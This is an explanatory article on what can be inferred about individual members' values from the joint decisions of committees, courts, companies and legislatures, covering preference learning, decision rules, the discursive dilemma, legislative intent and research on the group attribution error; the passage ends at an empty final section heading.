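# Inferring Individual Values from the Behavior of Teams and Institutions

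## What does it mean to infer a person's values from what a group did?

Inferring individual values from group behavior means working out what each member of a household, team, committee or firm wanted when the record covers only what they did together. Suppose a committee of three meets in private to consider a project, and the minutes record only that it was approved. Nobody noted the votes, and there may not have been a vote at all. An observer who concludes that the first member wanted the project because she was on the committee that approved it is guessing about how the committee works. That member may have argued against the project and lost, or let the chair decide without thinking about it herself.

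"Values" here means how someone ranks outcomes, not what they believe will bring them about. A joint outcome is a result recorded for a group as a whole, such as a purchase, a ruling or a product.

Some real committees work almost exactly like the imaginary one. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, studied the Swiss court that hears asylum appeals in panels of three and does not publish individual votes. In September 2007 a panel chaired by a center-right judge rejected a Guinean man's appeal. About six weeks later the same three judges, now chaired by a centrist, sent a very similar Guinean case back for reconsideration. A reader who had seen only one of the rulings might have concluded that all three judges were strict, or that all three were lenient, depending on which ruling it was.

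### One choice, one chooser

Preference learning means inferring what someone wants from evidence such as their choices. The learner may be a person, a statistical method or an AI system. It usually starts with the options someone had and the one they took. The learner assumes that people tend to choose what they like better, though not every time, and searches for the ranking that would make the observed choices most probable. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models many kinds of human behavior this way, as choices from a set of options. The probability of each choice rises exponentially with its reward, a number representing how much the person values it.

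Developers of language models use a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which each answer has a hidden score and the chance that someone prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Developers use the formula in reverse to estimate the scores from how often people prefer each answer. Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar for sequences of actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off time, distance,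 hills and scenery.

All of this assumes that each choice has one decision maker. That is reasonable when someone alone at a screen compares two answers. The assumption is a little less safe for a trip, since a couple who argued about whether to take the motorway would be recorded as one traveler.

Human feedback stretches the assumption in another way, because the comparisons come from many people. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods fit a single reward function and treat disagreement among these people as noise. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this pooling yields a score that depends partly on how the developers sampled and combined the comparisons, rather than a neutral "human preference". Repairs such as fitting a separate reward model to each person or subgroup work because every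 comparison still has one author. The committee's approval has three possible authors, and no individual choice to attribute to any of them.

### What stands between a member and the outcome

Between what a member values and what the group does there are several steps, and an observer has to reverse all of them. Each member i arrives at a position pᵢ, for or against, which depends on her values, her beliefs and the options on the table. The group then turns positions into an outcome:

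outcome = D(p₁, p₂, p₃; w₁, w₂, w₃)

D is the decision rule, the formal or informal procedure that turns members' positions into the group's choice. The w's are decision weights, which represent how strongly each member's preferences count. Economists who study households call them Pareto weights. The observer sees the left-hand side and wants to infer the values contained in the p's.

The rule a group uses to combine its members' preferences can change what it chooses, even if the preferences stay the same. Suppose three friends rate two holiday destinations out of ten. The first gets 10, 10 and 1, and the second gets 6 from everybody. If the friends go by the average, the first destination wins, 7 to 6. If they go by their least happy member, a rule that designers of recommendation software call "least misery", the second wins, 6 to 1. Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci (2023), in *Predicting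 Group Choices from Group Profiles*, list half a dozen such rules and point out that an outsider generally does not know which one a real group will use. Their task is also easier than inferring members' values from a group's choice, because they start from the members' ratings and predict the choice.

It is just as hard to tell from outside how much weight each member's opinion carried. Parady, Oyama and Chikaraishi (2023), in *Text-aided Group Decision-making Process Observation Method (x-GDP)*, asked 217 groups of friends in Tokyo, mostly students, to choose a restaurant and then eat there. Each person first ranked the candidates in private, and the group then decided in a chat that the researchers could read. In one group of five, a student kept pushing for French food in Ginza, an expensive district, and posted the menu. Another preferred meat but said he would go along. The group went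 to Ginza. The researchers conclude that the insistent student's opinion carried more weight, and that nobody could have known this from the outcome alone.

In their data, 11.3% of the three-person groups chose a restaurant that was every member's favorite, 33.0% chose the favorite of two members, 37.1% chose the favorite of one, and 18.6% chose a restaurant that was nobody's favorite. Averaged over these groups, an observer who assumed the chosen restaurant was a given member's first choice would have been right only about 46% of the time. The members were friends with no money at stake between them, and most of the groups reported no internal hierarchy, so there is little reason to expect individual preferences to be easier to infer from the choices of a company department.

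Beliefs cause a different problem because they affect the position itself. Two committee members may both want less traffic in town but disagree about whether a new bridge would reduce it, so one favors the bridge and the other opposes it despite their shared values. Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, found that members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee voted differently partly because they wanted different policies and partly because they read the economy differently. Even a full record of votes would therefore reflect beliefs as well as values. A vote also does not always express the voter's own position. Fischman (2007), in *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus*, estimated that judges on three-member American panels disagreed substantially more often than they dissented.

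A learner can sometimes separate goals from beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated two artificial "humans" who had the same goals but different beliefs about their environment, and so made different choices. The paper's method recovered the same reward function from both. But it used each chooser's own decisions, which the committee's observer does not have.

An observer also needs to know what options the group had. If the committee could only approve this project or hand its budget back, approval would show only that members preferred the project to losing the money. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives a small example in which a simulated person moves around a grid. The person considers only routes that end at the square marked "goal", because people take a goal to be where one stops. The robot watching assumes the person considered other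 routes too, so it can mistake a route the person never considered for one the person rejected.

### Counting the committee

With some of these unknowns removed, we can calculate how much the observer learns from "approved." Assume that each of the three members is equally likely to support (Y) or oppose (N) the project, independently of the others. There are then eight equally likely combinations, from YYY to NNN. The observer crosses out those that do not fit the outcome and counts how often a given member is a supporter in the rest.

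| Rule and outcome | What remains | Chance that a given member is a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decides, approved | YYY, YYN, YNY, NYY | 3/4 |
| Approval needs unanimity, approved | YYY | 1 |
| First member decides as chair, approved | YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN | 1 for the chair, 1/2 for the others |
| One unknown member decides, approved | 12 of 24 cases | 2/3 |
| Approval needs unanimity, rejected | All except YYY | 3/7 |

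Under majority rule, the first member has a Y in three of the four remaining combinations, so the probability that this member has a Y is 3/4. If a known chair decides alone, we learn the chair's position from the approval, but the probability for each of the other two members stays at 1/2.

When the decider is unknown, each of the three members is equally likely to have decided, so there are 8 × 3 = 24 cases. The decider is a supporter in 12 of them. In those 12, the first member is a supporter in all four cases where she decides, two of the four where the second member decides, and two of the four where the third decides. The probability that she is a supporter is therefore 8/12, or 2/3.

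People are most likely to misread the row for rejection under unanimity. A single opponent can block the project, so seven combinations remain possible, and a given member is an opponent in four of them. The probability that she opposed it is therefore 4/7, or 57%, barely above the observer's initial 50%. A rejection is nearly useless for judging any one person, even though an approval under the same rule shows that every member was in favor.

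An observer who does not know the voting rule can count the combinations that fit the approval under each possible rule. Suppose majority and unanimity seem equally likely beforehand. Four combinations fit an approval by majority and one fits a unanimous approval. A given member is a supporter in four of those five, so the probability that the member is a supporter is 4/5. The approval also makes majority rule four times as likely as unanimity, because committees that need unanimity approve things less often.

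The starting assumptions matter too. If each member had only a one-in-five chance of liking such a project, approval by majority raises that chance to 9/13, about 69%, instead of 75%. Whether the members judge independently matters more. Three members who always think alike are all supporters after any approval and all opponents after any rejection, whatever the rule. Real committees fall somewhere between independence and complete agreement, since the same people often appoint all the members. A "supporter" in this arithmetic is only someone who favored approval, and counting Ys can't show why she favored it.

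### Would more data settle it?

One approval is weak evidence of a person's values, and collecting more approvals may not be enough to determine them. Identification concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine an unknown quantity. Statisticians call the quantity point identified if the data would narrow it to a single value, and partially identified if they would narrow it only to a range. Identification therefore depends on the kind of data rather than the sample size.

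Suppose the same three people consider thousands of projects and independently support shares a, b and c of them. Under majority rule, the committee approves a share equal to ab + ac + bc − 2abc. With enough meetings, the observer can learn that share as precisely as she likes. A share of one half fits three members who each support half of all projects, but it fits equally well a committee with one member who supports everything, one who supports nothing and one who supports half. More meetings cannot distinguish these cases, because the observer has only one number from which to infer three. If instead a known chair always decides, the approval rate is the chair's own rate, so the chair's rate is point-identified, but the observer learns nothing about the other two members.

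The Swiss court offers a case in between, since its judges rotate through different panels. If the middle judge of three always decides, the strictest judge on the whole court never casts the deciding opinion, because on every panel somebody is more lenient. Hangartner and colleagues point out that the data can still reveal who she is, and that she is stricter than the next strictest judge. How much stricter, they cannot tell. (In the event they found that a mixture of rules fitted best, with the chair deciding in about 45% of cases and the majority in the rest.)

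Crowds of individual choosers raise the same difficulty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons between two options cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied population. For example, suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 in a population where half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. If each comparison comes from a different anonymous person, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two populations. Asking people to rank all three options would distinguish them.

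Even one person's behavior is not enough to determine her values. Rawat and Rust count 321 unknown numbers for rewards, beliefs and patience together in a model with ten situations and three possible actions, while complete knowledge of the person's behavior supplies only 20. Researchers close the gap with assumptions, such as that the person's beliefs are accurate, but a model with a wrong assumption can fit the behavior perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that behavior cannot reveal what a person wants without some assumption about how she plans. For a group, the unknowns also include its decision rule and the weight each member's preferences carry. A mild preference with a large weight can lead to the same outcomes as a strong preference with a small weight.

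### Wanting, contributing, influencing and being responsible

In ordinary talk about groups, people conflate several questions. "She was behind the project" might mean that she wanted it, that she did the work, that it would have failed without her or that she should be held responsible for it, and any one of these can be true when the others are false.

Suppose the committee members are Ruth, Omar and Jens, who decide by majority, and all three vote for the project. Ruth wrote the cost study that made the project workable. She privately hopes it won't go ahead, but she had promised Omar her vote. Jens very much wants the project but has done nothing to help it.

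Ruth contributed much more than the others, so any sensible scheme for assigning credit, meaning each member's share of the joint outcome, would put her first. But judged by values, she is the project's only opponent. Influence is how far the group's choice would change if one member's position changed. It is zero for each of the three votes in favor, including that of Jens, who wanted the project most, because the project passes 2–1 without any one of them.

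Chockler and Halpern (2018) define responsibility formally in *Responsibility and Blame*. A voter's responsibility is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of other votes that would have to change to make that voter's vote decisive. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's responsibility is 1. On the committee it is 1/2 each, the same for Ruth, who dreaded the project, as for Jens.

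This measure does not simply track voting power either. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters on the winning side, one with 1,000 votes and the other with a single vote. If the first voter can split his votes, the second still has a responsibility of 1/2, because an even split would have made the single vote decisive.

Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, but no marksman knows which he has. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of both measures, so a marksman who hoped for a blank has the same blame as one who hoped for the live round.

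## Can a group hold values that its members do not?

People often say that a committee wants a bridge, that a company wants to expand or that the electorate prefers lower taxes. Such a statement can be true for several different reasons, and ordinary wording doesn't show which one the speaker means. Whether an observer can learn anything about an individual member from the statement depends on which reason makes it true.

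### What "the group wants it" can mean

On the simplest reading, a group's attitude is a summary of its members' attitudes. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that talk of a group's mind is a metaphor. For Quinton, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that "all or most industrial workers are so minded". Philosophers call such an attitude summative. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List prefers "aggregate", which also covers averages, and points out that the people need not think of themselves as a group. Everybody born in a certain year, for example, can have an aggregate attitude.

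If Quinton's reading is right, an observer can use proportions to estimate what a member values. When a committee of three "favors" a project because two of its members do, a member picked at random has a 2/3 probability of favoring it. An average may not support even that estimate. Ten voters whose average confidence in a candidate's victory is 60% may be six people who are certain she will win and four who are certain she will lose, in which case none of them is 60% confident.

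In List's terms, an attitude is common when every member holds it, believes the others hold it, believes the others believe the others hold it, and so on. Banknotes, for example, keep their value because of common beliefs. Common attitudes allow the safest inference from group to individual, since by definition every member has them. But it is hard to tell whether an attitude is common, because a group may behave the same way when its members only think the others hold it. List cites research on university campuses, where students believed that others were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves. A visitor who saw them drinking together would infer that they were enthusiastic about it, when many of them were not.

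Two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow do not thereby intend to visit it together, even if both know of the other's plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) uses this example to explain why many philosophers think a joint intention is more than a sum of individual ones. Margaret Gilbert, in work beginning with *On Social Facts* (1989), argues that it also requires a joint commitment. Suppose three friends agree to spend Saturday at the lake, though one of them would rather stay at home. On Gilbert's account they have committed themselves as a body, so none of them can cancel the plan alone, and each may reproach a friend who drives to the mountains instead. "We intend to go to the lake" is true of all three, and the reluctant friend owes the others her part even though she would still rather stay at home.

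Finally, a corporate attitude is held by an organized group that is itself an agent, meaning that it has beliefs and goals and acts on them. List's candidates include courts, companies, universities and states, but not the people who happen to be in Times Square at some moment. A state may act on assessments by its intelligence services that most citizens have never thought about.

| Kind of attitude | What makes the statement true | What follows about a given member |
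|---|---|---|
| Summative | Most or all members hold the attitude | She probably holds it |
| Common | All members hold it, and all are aware of this | She holds it |
| Joint commitment | Members have committed themselves to it together | She owes the others her part, whatever she prefers |
| Corporate | The attitude guides what the organization does | Nothing, without knowing how the organization forms its attitudes |

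"The department prefers the first candidate" could be true in any of these senses. A preference learner that treats every such statement as summative will attribute the preference to people who only agreed to go along with it and people who have never heard of the candidate.

### Three workers and a safety device

A large organization can obviously have goals that some of its members don't share. It is harder to see how a small group in which everyone takes part and has an equal vote could end up with a view that every member rejects. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) gives an example. Three workers who own a company together must decide whether to forgo a pay raise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Their views are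 as follows.

| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the measure be effective? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we forgo the raise? | No | No | No | No |

Each worker is consistent: each rejects a different premise, and therefore the conclusion that they should give up the raise. Yet every premise has a two-to-one majority. If the workers vote on each premise and the decision follows from those results, they give up the raise, but if they vote only on the raise itself, they unanimously keep it.

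Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' majority on every question, or it can make sure that its answers fit together, but it has no guarantee of doing both. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general version in 2002, which Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out. When questions are connected as these are, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

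- It works for any consistent combination of individual views.
- It gives every member's views equal weight.
- It settles each question only from the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

Groups can avoid contradictions by giving up one of the conditions, for example by requiring a larger majority. With four connected questions, a threshold above three quarters rules out contradictions, but among three workers that means unanimity. The company would then reject the sacrifice and have no view on the danger, the device or the loss. List and Pettit prefer to drop the third condition, so that the group's answer to one question can depend on what members think about other questions.

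Besides the premise-based procedure, Moen describes one that picks the consistent set of answers closest to those the members gave. The workers gave twelve answers. Forgoing the raise and accepting all the premises would override six of them, while keeping the raise and dropping any one premise would override only four. Under this procedure the company therefore keeps the raise, although it needs a tie-breaker to decide which premise to drop. So whether a company of the same three people with the same opinions gives up its raise can depend on the procedure it uses.

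The problem can arise in real groups even when they vote on conclusions rather than premises. The US Supreme Court votes on outcomes, and in 1949 it upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., bring certain suits in federal court. Three justices relied on one constitutional ground and two on another. Six of the nine rejected the first ground and seven rejected the second, so the Court would have struck the law down if it had voted on each ground separately.

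Pettit argues that voting on conclusions doesn't avoid the problem for long, because past decisions become premises for later ones. Suppose a political party with three members votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide about the rest of the budget. Two members want to spend more there as well, one because she was willing to raise taxes and the other because he opposed the defense increase. But only a cut is consistent with the earlier votes. The party must either adopt a cut that only one member supports or ignore its commitments and, Pettit says, become a laughing-stock. If it adopts the cut, an outsider who infers the members' views from that policy alone will be wrong about two of the three.

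### Working back from the company's decision

List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgment on a question depends on its members' whole sets of judgments, not just their judgments about that question. List calls this holistic supervenience. Suppose all three workers had opposed the sacrifice because they believed the device didn't work. Their three answers about the sacrifice would still be No, but the second premise would now fail, so the company would keep the raise instead of sacrificing it.

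An observer can calculate how reliably the company's decision indicates a worker's views. Assume that each worker is equally likely to answer Yes or No to each premise, independently of everything else. If the observer knows that the company has given up the raise and that it decides by premises, then at least two of the three workers must have supported each premise. That leaves four possible patterns of answers per premise and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations. A given worker supports any one premise in three of its four patterns, so she supports all three premises in 27 of the 64 combinations.

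The probability that she favored the sacrifice is therefore 42%. This is higher than the observer's initial 1/8, but she is still more likely to have opposed it. Most of the workers opposed the sacrifice in about two thirds of the combinations, and all three opposed it in six combinations (9% of the total). If the company had voted directly on the raise, the probability that a given worker favored the sacrifice would have been 15/22, or 68%.

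The observer learns more about the workers' views on the premises. For each premise, the probability that a given worker agreed with it is 3/4, the same as for a majority vote on a single question. So it matters a great deal which questions the group put to its members, but a record of only the final decision doesn't include this.

The example also doesn't clearly show that groups have *values* of their own, because two of the premises are beliefs about the world. A thinks the device won't work and B thinks there is little danger, but both might gladly pay for safety if they saw the facts differently. Only C objects to the cost. All three reject the company's judgment, but A and B may share its apparent ranking of safety over pay.

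The same arithmetic applies, however, when every premise is a value judgment. Suppose a charity's three trustees fund a project only if it is fair to other applicants, respects the recipients' dignity and does enough extra good to justify passing over a cheaper alternative. They may agree on all the facts, yet each may think the project fails a different condition. If the charity decides by majority vote on each condition, all three will pass by two votes to one, and it will fund a project that every trustee thinks it wrong to fund.

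### Is there a mind there?

Pettit concludes from cases like these that some groups are agents in addition to their members. He holds that a system has beliefs and intentions of its own if it forms them, revises them and acts on them in a reasonably rational way over time. A group that holds itself to its premises and past commitments does this, and its views can differ from those of all its members. Pettit accepts that copying every worker's judgments and willingness to accept the procedure would also copy the company's judgments. He also grants that such agents are limited, with no perception or memory apart from their members', and calls them "crudely robotic".

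Moen replies that this picture leaves out what the members know. Worker A thinks the danger is serious but doesn't want to lose the raise. If she expects the chair to count votes on each premise, she can say that the danger is slight. Since B already thinks it is slight, A's one insincere answer is enough to defeat the first premise and keep the raise.

Moen's example is a committee that will give a junior academic tenure only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both, another doubts her teaching and the third doubts her research. If the two doubters care mostly about the tenure decision, they can vote that she is neither, and the committee will refuse her whether it votes on research and teaching separately or directly on tenure. If they care more about having the committee endorse their views on research and teaching, she gets tenure under either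 procedure, because they will vote for it even though they think she doesn't deserve it. So the outcome depends on what the members care about and not on the voting procedure, which was supposed to be the group's mind.

If members do vote like this, the decision becomes better evidence again when they care mainly about the outcome, since it now follows what most of them wanted. But the group's stated reasons become worse evidence. Moen imagines a party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, and to make sure the policy fails, they vote against every premise that supports it, including the one about global warming. As a result, the party officially denies something that all its members believe.

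List and Pettit suggest dealing with strategic voting either by choosing a procedure that suits what members care about or by building a culture in which people approve of honest voting. According to Moen, the first remedy leaves the members in control, and the second is unlikely to work where dishonest voting gets most members what they want. But he accepts that if members preferred to vote honestly, the procedure would determine the group's attitudes and the group would be the kind of agent realists describe. His argument also assumes that voters know how much support each premise has. Examples with three voters can't show how often members of real committees prefer to vote honestly or have that knowledge.

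*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) extends the argument to whoever sets the agenda. A chair who wants to keep the raise can put only the last question to a vote, while one who wants the device can have the workers vote on the premises instead. Moen holds that we should attribute no more minds than we need to explain what happens, and here the minds of the chair and the workers are enough. Talk of what the company wants may still be a useful fiction.

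Pettit defended realism against this kind of view in 2014. As Moen reports, Pettit accepts that "the bond market thinks" is only a metaphor. But if we can reliably predict an organization by treating it as having beliefs and goals, and can't predict it from its members' attitudes alone, Pettit sees no further fact that would make its agency fictional. List and Pettit compare members to neurons, which we also ignore when we explain what a person does. Moen objects that members, unlike neurons, can vote strategically.

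Another objection is that we can identify a group's intention only through a rule that derives it from the members' attitudes. We can see that a person is angry, but to know that a committee has decided something, we have to know which votes or signatures count as its decision. A rule like majority voting can produce contradictions, and a rational agent would have to depart from it. The case for a separate group mind therefore assumes that a group can have an identifiable intention that no such rule determines. If that assumption is false, the contradictions suggest that groups are not rational agents at all.

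A realist could answer that the premise-based procedure is also a rule, and is consistent. But then anyone who knew the rule and every member's answers could work out the group's view, though no one could infer the members' answers from that view.

### What did the legislature intend?

This dispute matters in law because courts interpret statutes partly by asking what the legislature intended. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle summed up the skeptics' view by calling Congress a "they", not an "it". Majorities may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, in which case the result depends on who arranges the votes. Legislators who vote the same way may also want different things. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler 2017) describes two legislators who prefer the same policy, one because she thinks it will be more effective than the alternative and the other because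 he thinks it will be less effective but will look good enough. A court that inferred from their votes that both wanted an effective policy would attribute to the second legislator the opposite of what he wanted.

Richard Ekins, a legal scholar, argued in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012) that a legislature's intent is the plan set out in the bill, understood as if a single reasonable lawmaker had chosen it, rather than the sum of its members' intentions. In his view, legislators have a joint intention because they share the aim of changing the law when there is reason to and accept common procedures for doing it. People in a park who all run for the same shelter when it rains have only matching intentions.

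Grinsell notes in *The Best of All Possible Congresses* that the plan therefore belongs to every member, including those who voted against the bill and those who didn't know what was in it. An observer could be right about legislative intent in Ekins's sense and learn nothing about any member's values beyond a willingness to follow the rules. Grinsell objects that Ekins describes an ideal legislature and offers little help to a judge when a real one passes contradictory provisions because its members couldn't agree on a compromise.

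Doerfler agrees with Ekins that a shared intention is not a sum of individual intentions, but thinks Congress lacks one. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its people have never heard of, because they share an intention to leave legal strategy to the general counsel. Members of Congress have made no such delegation to a bill's sponsors, and they have no method for reconciling what a committee meant with what the sponsors of later amendments meant. They reliably share only the intention to enact the text. Doerfler concludes that judges should treat legislative intent as a useful fiction and read a statute as though it had one author.

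Tan (2024) still defends the method of adding up in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*. On this view, a legislature intends whatever a large enough share of its members intend. Many members haven't studied the bill, but Tan argues that they usually defer to those who have, and so intend it to do whatever those members intend.

One of Tan's examples shows how a vote alone can mislead. An Australian senator proposed an amendment to make clear that a law on processing asylum seekers in other countries did not authorize otherwise illegal acts. A senior government senator said the amendment was unnecessary because the law could not authorize such acts anyway. The opposition accepted this assurance, and the amendment failed. From the vote alone, one might infer that most senators wanted officials to have immunity, but Tan infers from the debate that they did not. Even so, a senator who deferred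 to her party's experts revealed more about her trust in them than about her views on asylum.

Cross (2022), in *Disaggregating Legislative Intent*, proposes that a statute carries the intentions of many individual legislators, which don't have to merge into a single intent. This avoids the argument over whether Congress is an "it". But judges would then have to find out what each legislator wanted, and they can't learn this from the enacted text, which is the joint outcome.

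## How well do people judge members by their group's decisions?

Someone who hears on the news that a town has voted down a new school, or that a foreign government has recalled its ambassador, usually forms some idea of what the people there want. Psychologists have tested inferences like these since the 1980s and found that people pay too little attention to how the group reached its decision. Scott Allison and David Messick named the mistake in 1985. The group attribution error is the tendency to assume that a group's decision reflects its members' attitudes, even when the observer has information that suggests otherwise. (Psychologists also use the name for the reverse mistake, judging a whole group by one of its members.)

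### The same votes under a different rule

In one of the 1985 experiments, Allison and Messick told participants that a country's leader had decided either to open or to break off diplomatic relations with a country called Berelone. Depending on the participant, the leader was the American president, the Dutch prime minister or the Soviet president. Participants then estimated how a typical citizen of the leader's country felt about Berelone. *Threat and the Group Attribution Error* (Corneille, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) reports that participants thought citizens were friendlier towards Berelone when their leader had opened relations, and that this effect was much stronger for the Soviet Union.

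Some inference of this kind is reasonable, because leaders and citizens hear much of the same news and elected leaders have reasons to do what voters want. But Soviet citizens had less say in their country's foreign policy than Americans or the Dutch, so their leader's decision should be the weakest evidence of their views. Allison and Messick first suggested that participants expected Soviet citizens to agree with their leader more than Americans would with theirs, but a follow-up study did not support this.

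In other experiments, either a leader decided a question without a vote, or the public decided it in a vote with a turnout of over 90% or about 50%. In all three cases, participants assumed that individuals agreed with the outcome, including when there had been no vote.

Another design, which also goes back to the 1985 paper, makes the mistake easier to see, because it tells participants how the members voted. They read that 57% of a group supported a proposal. Some of them also read that it needed 50% to pass, and so passed, while others read that it needed 67%, and so failed. All of them then rate the attitude of a typical member. The outcome follows from the two percentages, so it adds no information about the voters, and a careful observer would give the same rating either way. Yet participants generally rate the typical member as more favorable when the proposal passed. One possible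 reason is that 57% tells them how many members were in favor but not how strongly anyone felt, and they use the outcome to fill the gap. (An observer who doesn't know the votes does have to use the outcome, but should give it less weight when a chair decides alone than when a majority does.)

People make the same mistake about individuals. In *Self-Serving Outcome-Biases in Trait Judgments about the Self* (Allison, Uhles and colleagues, 2006), participants judged a teacher who answered 70% of the questions on a competency test correctly. They thought her more competent when the pass mark was 65% than when it was 75%. In a second experiment, each participant read about two tests on which she scored 70%, one with each pass mark. They judged her competent after the test she passed and incompetent after the one she failed, even though they knew the change in the pass mark was arbitrary.

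People may also assume that a majority of a group supported every outcome. In *The Belief in Majority Determination of Group Decision Outcomes*, Allison (1995) tested a formula for predicting how much popular support people think an outcome had. It worked well when it predicted that they would see majority support and poorly when it predicted that they would see only minority support. Outcomes with only minority support are fairly common. Bill Clinton, for example, won the 1992 US presidential election with 43% of the popular vote.

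Most of these experiments are decades old, and no independent team appears to have published a preregistered replication of the 1985 group experiments. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues did preregister a replication of a 1988 experiment on a related bias, the tendency to rate the same decision more favorably when it turns out well. Their paper, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reports that outcomes again affected the ratings, this time with 692 participants instead of 20.

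### Groups that people fear

Corneille and colleagues tested whether the error grows when a group seems threatening. Students at a Belgian university read a made-up story about members of the Front National, a French far-right party, in a small town. The members voted on whether their town council representatives should support spending a budget surplus on night security patrols, and 57% were in favor. Some students read that 4% of the town supported the party. Others read that 40% did, and that the vote would therefore probably affect the whole town. The students then rated a typical member's attitude to the patrols from 1 (very unfavorable) to 9 (very favorable).

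| Party's support in the town | Average rating if the proposal passed | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.12 | 5.93 |
| 40% | 7.18 | 5.34 |

The outcome did not significantly affect the ratings when the party was small, but it shifted them by 1.84 points when the party was large. The students also thought members of the larger party agreed with each other more (5.4 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale), although the vote split was identical.

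In a second study, the students judged whether a typical member would prefer the patrols or a rival plan, a propaganda campaign in the local secondary school. They weren't told how many members supported the campaign. On a scale from 1 for the campaign to 9 for the patrols, students who read about the larger party averaged 5.93 when the patrol proposal passed and 4.27 when it failed. Corneille and colleagues conclude that a failed vote led these students to think the members preferred the campaign, even though 57% had just voted for the patrols. The two averages differ significantly, but the 4.27 comes from only 15 students whose answers varied widely, so it isn't clearly below the scale's midpoint of 5.

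Threat is also hard to separate from size here, because 57% of a large party is many more people than 57% of a small one. The researchers acknowledge this but see no reason why size alone would make a group look more united. Students who read about the larger party misjudged what its members wanted done with the money, but they did not rate those members as more intolerant, aggressive or stupid.

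Threat might also explain the odd result about the Soviet Union, since Americans had reason to fear it in 1985. But Corneille and colleagues proposed this explanation 16 years later, and the original experiment did not measure how threatened anyone felt.

### When people notice the rule

People do sometimes take the decision rule into account. Corneille and colleagues cite experiments from 1990 in which the error was strong when the decision had little personal relevance for participants and disappeared when it had a lot. Their own results seem to show the opposite, since a far-right party with 40% support presumably mattered more to the students than one with 4%. Corneille and colleagues suggest, in what they describe as speculation, that people think more carefully when they have a practical stake in the result but less carefully when a group offends their values.

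The error also tends to disappear when people judge their own group. They are more likely to explain its decisions by its rules and other constraints, and to explain another group's decisions by what its members are like. This could be because they know their own group better, but Mackie and Ahn (1998), in *Ingroup and Outgroup Inferences*, found that people allow for rules selectively, in their own group's favor. Participants read about members of their own group and of another group who performed almost identically twice, but succeeded once and failed once because of an arbitrary rule. After the first result, participants judged by the outcome. The second result made the role of the rule obvious. A later success by their own group still improved their opinion of it, but they disregarded a later failure. They did the opposite with the other group.

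People are just as selective when they judge themselves. Allison and colleagues gave students a bogus personality test and told them that they, or a fellow student called Chris, had scored in the 70th percentile. The score was labeled "broad-minded" if the cutoff was the 65th percentile and "narrow-minded" if it was the 75th. On a nine-point scale, ratings of Chris's broad-mindedness rose by 1.50 points after the good label and fell by 1.56 after the bad one. Students' ratings of themselves rose by 1.39 and fell by only 0.18. So if someone attributes her own department's unpopular decision to its procedures and a rival department's to its staff, her explanation is weak evidence about her colleagues, though she may be right about them.

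### One mind or many

People also tend to expect less individual thought from a group's members when they see the group itself as having a mind. Psychologists asked people online to rate how far each of various groups, such as McDonald's, the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users, "has a mind of its own", meaning that it can think, plan and form intentions. Participants then rated each group's average member in the same way. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.60 across 20 groups and −0.71 in a second study with 20 other groups.

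Ratings of real groups can't show what causes this, because a corporation and a crowd of website users differ in many ways. In a third study, the researchers described the same student clubs differently to different people. In one version, the drama club's members were all final-year students from Ypsilanti, Michigan, who lived in the same house. In the other, they came from around the world and lived all over the city. On a seven-point scale for having a mind, close-knit clubs scored 4.48 and their average members 5.43, while loose clubs scored 3.15 and their average members 6.05. So there is a trade-off, but it is only partial, and people still thought that the members of a close-knit club had more of a mind than the club did.

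Participants also held members of close-knit clubs more responsible for what the club did (4.49 against 3.38). They gave members more blame or credit for a joint action in the same groups where they thought members did less of their own thinking. None of these studies included questions about what members wanted, so they don't show that the trade-off causes the group attribution error. But an observer who expects little independent thought from members has less reason to ask whether any of them disagreed.

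### Watching the members act

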